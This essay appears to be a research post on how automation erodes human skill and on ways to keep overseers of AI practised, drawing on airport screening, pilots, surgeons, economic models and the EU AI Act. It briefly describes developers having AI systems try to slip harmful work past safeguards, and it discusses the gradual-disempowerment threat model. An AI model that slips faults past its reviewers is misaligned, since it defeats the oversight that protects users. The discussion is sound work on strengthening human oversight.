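Airport security officers look all day for weapons that are almost never there, and people are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

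Many airports deal with this by showing officers fake threats. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then immediately shows the officer whether she caught it. Officers see more threats than they otherwise would, and their managers get a continuous record of how many they catch.

However, people may learn the planted images instead of the skill. In laboratory versions of the screening task, J. David Smith and colleagues (2005) found that people became good at spotting repeated images but did much worse on new examples of the same kinds of object. Officers at an airport with a small library of fake gun images could therefore get excellent scores and still miss an unfamiliar gun.

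Planted faults in code would have the same weakness unless somebody kept inventing new ones. Gan and Gan point to one possible source of new faults. Developers already test their safeguards by having AI systems try to slip harmful work past them, and an organisation could reuse those attempts to test its human reviewers. The range of faults would then extend to whatever the attacking system could produce. The organisation would also need a reliable way to remove undetected planted faults before the software reached customers.

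### Surprise in the simulator

A 2011 review of medical training by McGaghie and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite, found that simulation with deliberate practice built specific skills better than traditional clinical teaching. It is less clear whether people can use what they learn in a simulator when they don't know what is coming.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that all airline pilots have to practise. The pilots responded well and consistently when an emergency happened the way it did in training, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same emergency came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots get plenty of practice at carrying out a response but little at recognising which one they need. Recognition is also the skill that overseers of AI need most.

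Making drills unpredictable may be a fairly simple remedy. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots in a simulator, half on predictable faults and half on faults that varied and came without warning. The second group coped better with a new surprise afterwards. The groups were small, and because the test came soon after the training, we don't know how long the benefit lasts. An organisation that already pays for drills could make this change at little extra cost.

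### Working with the AI switched off

Some employers keep AI out of part of the job. *Managing the Human Fallback* mentions hospitals and companies that set aside some work to be done without AI, require newcomers to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they can use it, or make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. The oil company Shell, for example, has early-career staff frame a problem themselves before they use AI on it.

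Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer looks like the best of these for experienced reviewers. They practise on current cases, including any strange ones, and still see the AI's answer in time to correct their mistakes. The organisation can also track how well they detect problems unaided by comparing each first judgment with what turned out to be true. But a reviewer who knows the system will check her work may spend only ten seconds on the first judgment. Some people also cheat, as many of Shen and Tamkin's pilot participants did when they were supposed to work without AI.

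Nobody appears to have shown that any of these arrangements preserves skill over several years. Gan and Gan propose a trial that could test this. Teams would receive an automated checker in random order, and researchers would periodically test them with it switched off. A second random draw would decide which teams got extra training to replace the practice they had lost. If only those teams kept their skill, lost practice would be the likely cause of the others' decline.

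### Surgical trainees with nothing to do

None of this helps newcomers who never get to do the work. *Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) describes how this happened to trainee surgeons. In an open operation, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee holds, cuts and stitches for hours and gradually takes on harder parts. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls all the main instruments alone from a console, so the trainees Beane describes mostly watched.

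Beane observed operations at five hospitals over two years and interviewed surgeons at 13 more. Only a minority of trainees became competent with the surgical robot. They did so by specialising early at the expense of their general training, rehearsing away from the operating room, and operating near the limits of their ability with little supervision. Their hospitals officially discouraged much of this. Other trainees finished with permission to use the robot but without much skill. We can't tell from Beane's observations and interviews how many patients the poor training affected, if any, but they provide a convincing account of why the teaching failed. Apprenticeship had worked because the expert needed help. Once the robot removed that need, any time a trainee spent at the controls slowed the operation.

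Code review by AI could do the same to junior programmers. A senior programmer who once gave routine reviews to a junior can now give them to an agent and get them back in minutes.

| Arrangement | What it mainly keeps up | Does it prepare people for unfamiliar faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators' shift minimum | Familiarity with the plant and the team | No, it counts hours |
| Reactor operators' tests and drills | Responses to listed faults | Partly |
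| Pilots' three takeoffs and landings | Basic handling | No, it counts landings |
| Rebuilding Ise Shrine | A whole craft, to one design | Hardly |
| Planted errors | Alertness, and detection of the planted kinds | Only if the kinds keep changing |
| Unannounced faults in a simulator | Recognition and diagnosis | Yes, within what the simulator can produce |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Unaided search on current work | Yes, when such faults occur |
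| Apprenticeship | Newcomers' skill and tacit knowledge | Yes, if juniors get difficult cases |

Arrangements that only count something are the easiest to enforce, which is probably why regulators like them. Gan and Gan suggest combining them with a test. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take a periodic test without the tool, and return to reviewing under supervision if they fell below the minimum. A test for overseers of AI should include kinds of faults they have not seen before.

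### Why a company might skip the practice

Managers seem to know about the problem. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of business leaders in which about half said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. But practice reduces output every week, and its benefits may not appear for years.

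*Managing the Human Fallback* models a firm whose AI is better than its worker whenever the AI functions. Each task the firm sends through the worker lowers today's output but helps to keep up her skill for the times when the AI fails. The share of the work she must be involved in for her skill to hold steady is:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is how fast she loses skill when the AI does the work, and φ is how fast she learns. In one of the model's illustrations, where γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5, she must be involved in 57 percent of the work if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and in 92 percent if it fails 5 percent of the time. The share is higher with the more reliable AI because, in the model, people learn partly from having to take over. A worker with a more reliable AI therefore needs more practice at a skill the firm is less likely ever to use.

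In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave cuts practice, or at best leaves it unchanged, when its AI becomes more reliable. It gives the most practice to its weakest workers, because they gain the most from each hour, and stops their practice once they are good enough to serve as a fallback. Such a firm has no reason to produce experts, so it would run short of teachers if it had to rebuild the skill.

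When workers can leave, a competitor may hire the people a firm has trained. In one numerical example with two identical firms, one ends up involving its workers fully and the other not at all. The firm that gives its workers no practice earns about 4 percent more per worker because it can use skill its rival paid to develop. The example assumes an AI system that fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, so it shows that freeloading can be profitable, but not how profitable it would be with today's tools.

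Workers' ability to change jobs can also help. Workers like jobs that improve their skills, so a firm that can't pay more than its rivals may offer practice to attract them. In the model, the firm gives that practice mainly to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI. They are the most likely to become the next experts, but the weakest workers then get less practice.

A company that pays a reviewer to learn its own codebase gets most of the benefit, because that knowledge is worth little elsewhere. It has less reason to pay for general skill at finding faults, which she can take to her next job. General skill is therefore more likely to need outside money or a rule that binds every company.

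Nuclear power shows how such a rule can work. Every American plant has to keep its operators in practice, so none can gain an advantage over another by skipping it, and customers largely cover the cost through the price of electricity. Such a rule would be harder to apply to software, because a company's competitors may be in countries without it. When a skill is needed only once in decades, the state may have to pay directly, as the American government did when it kept the Pantex technicians in practice while they waited for Fogbank. Otherwise workers have to practise in their own time, or people are harmed when nobody can find the error. An organisation that bears only part of that harm has even less reason to keep its workers in practice.

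### Counting the skill before automating the job

A company could at least estimate what it would lose before it automates a job. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a scoring method for this. They work at a research laboratory of the bank Santander, though the method is not the bank's official policy. Automation must first offer a net benefit of at least 15 percent. If it does, the company scores the risk of losing tacit knowledge:

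TKE = 0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3·IR + 0.3·CM

All the terms run from 0 to 1. κ is how much of the job's judgment people could write down. IR is how hard the loss would be to reverse, which depends on things like training time and whether only a few people have the knowledge. CM is how much damage mistakes would do. If the total is 0.70 or more, a person keeps the job. Further tests cover the company's ability to cope when the AI fails, possible trouble with regulators, and the trust of customers and staff. Depending on which test a job fails, the company might keep the person, let the AI assist her, or let the AI do the work under her supervision.

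In the worked examples, the company automates invoice entry, which scores zero for tacit knowledge, and keeps a person reviewing software architecture, which scores 0.80. A person also sorts incoming technical incidents, but only because the company would be too fragile without one. That job scores 0.08 for tacit knowledge, which seems far too low for work that involves recognising trouble early.

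The threshold also looks lenient. A job that requires five years' experience and expert judgment, and in which errors are costly, scores 0.56 and passes the tacit-knowledge test. The method does assume that the score rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. A job at 0.62 today would therefore cross the threshold within three years, and the company would have to reconsider.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the weights by internal consensus and have not yet tested whether the scores predict real losses. They acknowledge that two people might score the same job differently, and that a company could adjust the settings to justify a decision it had already made to save money. Under their method, a company gets a warning when AI accounts for at least 80 percent of the time in a process, but not if regulations require a human at some step. This exception is also a weakness, because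 a person can fill the required role without getting enough practice to maintain the skill.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Under changes that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

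Neither article sets a minimum amount of practice for overseers or requires anyone to test them with the AI switched off. A hospital could therefore appoint an excellent radiologist in 2027 and still rely on her in 2035, after she had spent eight years mostly confirming what the system found. A regulator might argue that she no longer had the necessary competence, but it would have little evidence without a test.

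The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that she can still tell when she should. It calls on employers to provide structured practice without AI, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". The pilots' 90-day rule does not require them to fly without autopilot. The article is also too pessimistic about regulation, because reactor operators have to demonstrate every year that they can recognise and handle faults. European regulators could ask something similar of the people who oversee high-risk AI, and the delay gives regulators time to work out the details.

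### Would anybody insist on taking control back?

A rule of this kind needs people with enough influence to demand it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could weaken that influence along with the skill. Economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, these institutions lose less by neglecting people's interests.

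On this account, each company or government hands over a little more work to AI because those that hold back fall behind, and no AI system has to seize power. The changes also reinforce one another. A company that needs few workers has more money for lobbying and less reason to lobby for workers' interests, and the resulting laws may speed up automation. People could end up unable to run things themselves or force a change.

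When a company can't release software without its reviewers, for example, managers have to listen if they refuse to approve a change. Once the company can manage without them, a refusal has little effect. The reviewers lose their bargaining power at about the same time as they lose their practice, so nobody is in a good position to demand that the practice be restored.

Critics reply that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, they could warn citizens about such a drift, negotiate for them and help them relearn what they had forgotten. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this is enough, because a user who follows an AI's advice to show restraint still loses out to competitors who don't. Their point is fair for companies in an open market but weaker where a law binds everyone, and aligned AI could help people agree on such a law.

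Another objection is that people don't need jobs to have power. Pensioners vote, own property and get a good deal of attention from politicians. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-funded states, which tend to neglect their citizens, but Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy. However, it was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that the institutions people have before they become less necessary matter a lot.

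The argument describes a pressure more convincingly than it predicts an outcome. Britain's defence ministry gave up most of its expertise in submarine design and later regained some of it at considerable expense. The ministry was paying for the boats, could eventually see that they were late, and had the authority to change the contract. Overseers of AI would be much worse placed if the system kept delivering on time and its errors harmed people who had no say in the contract.
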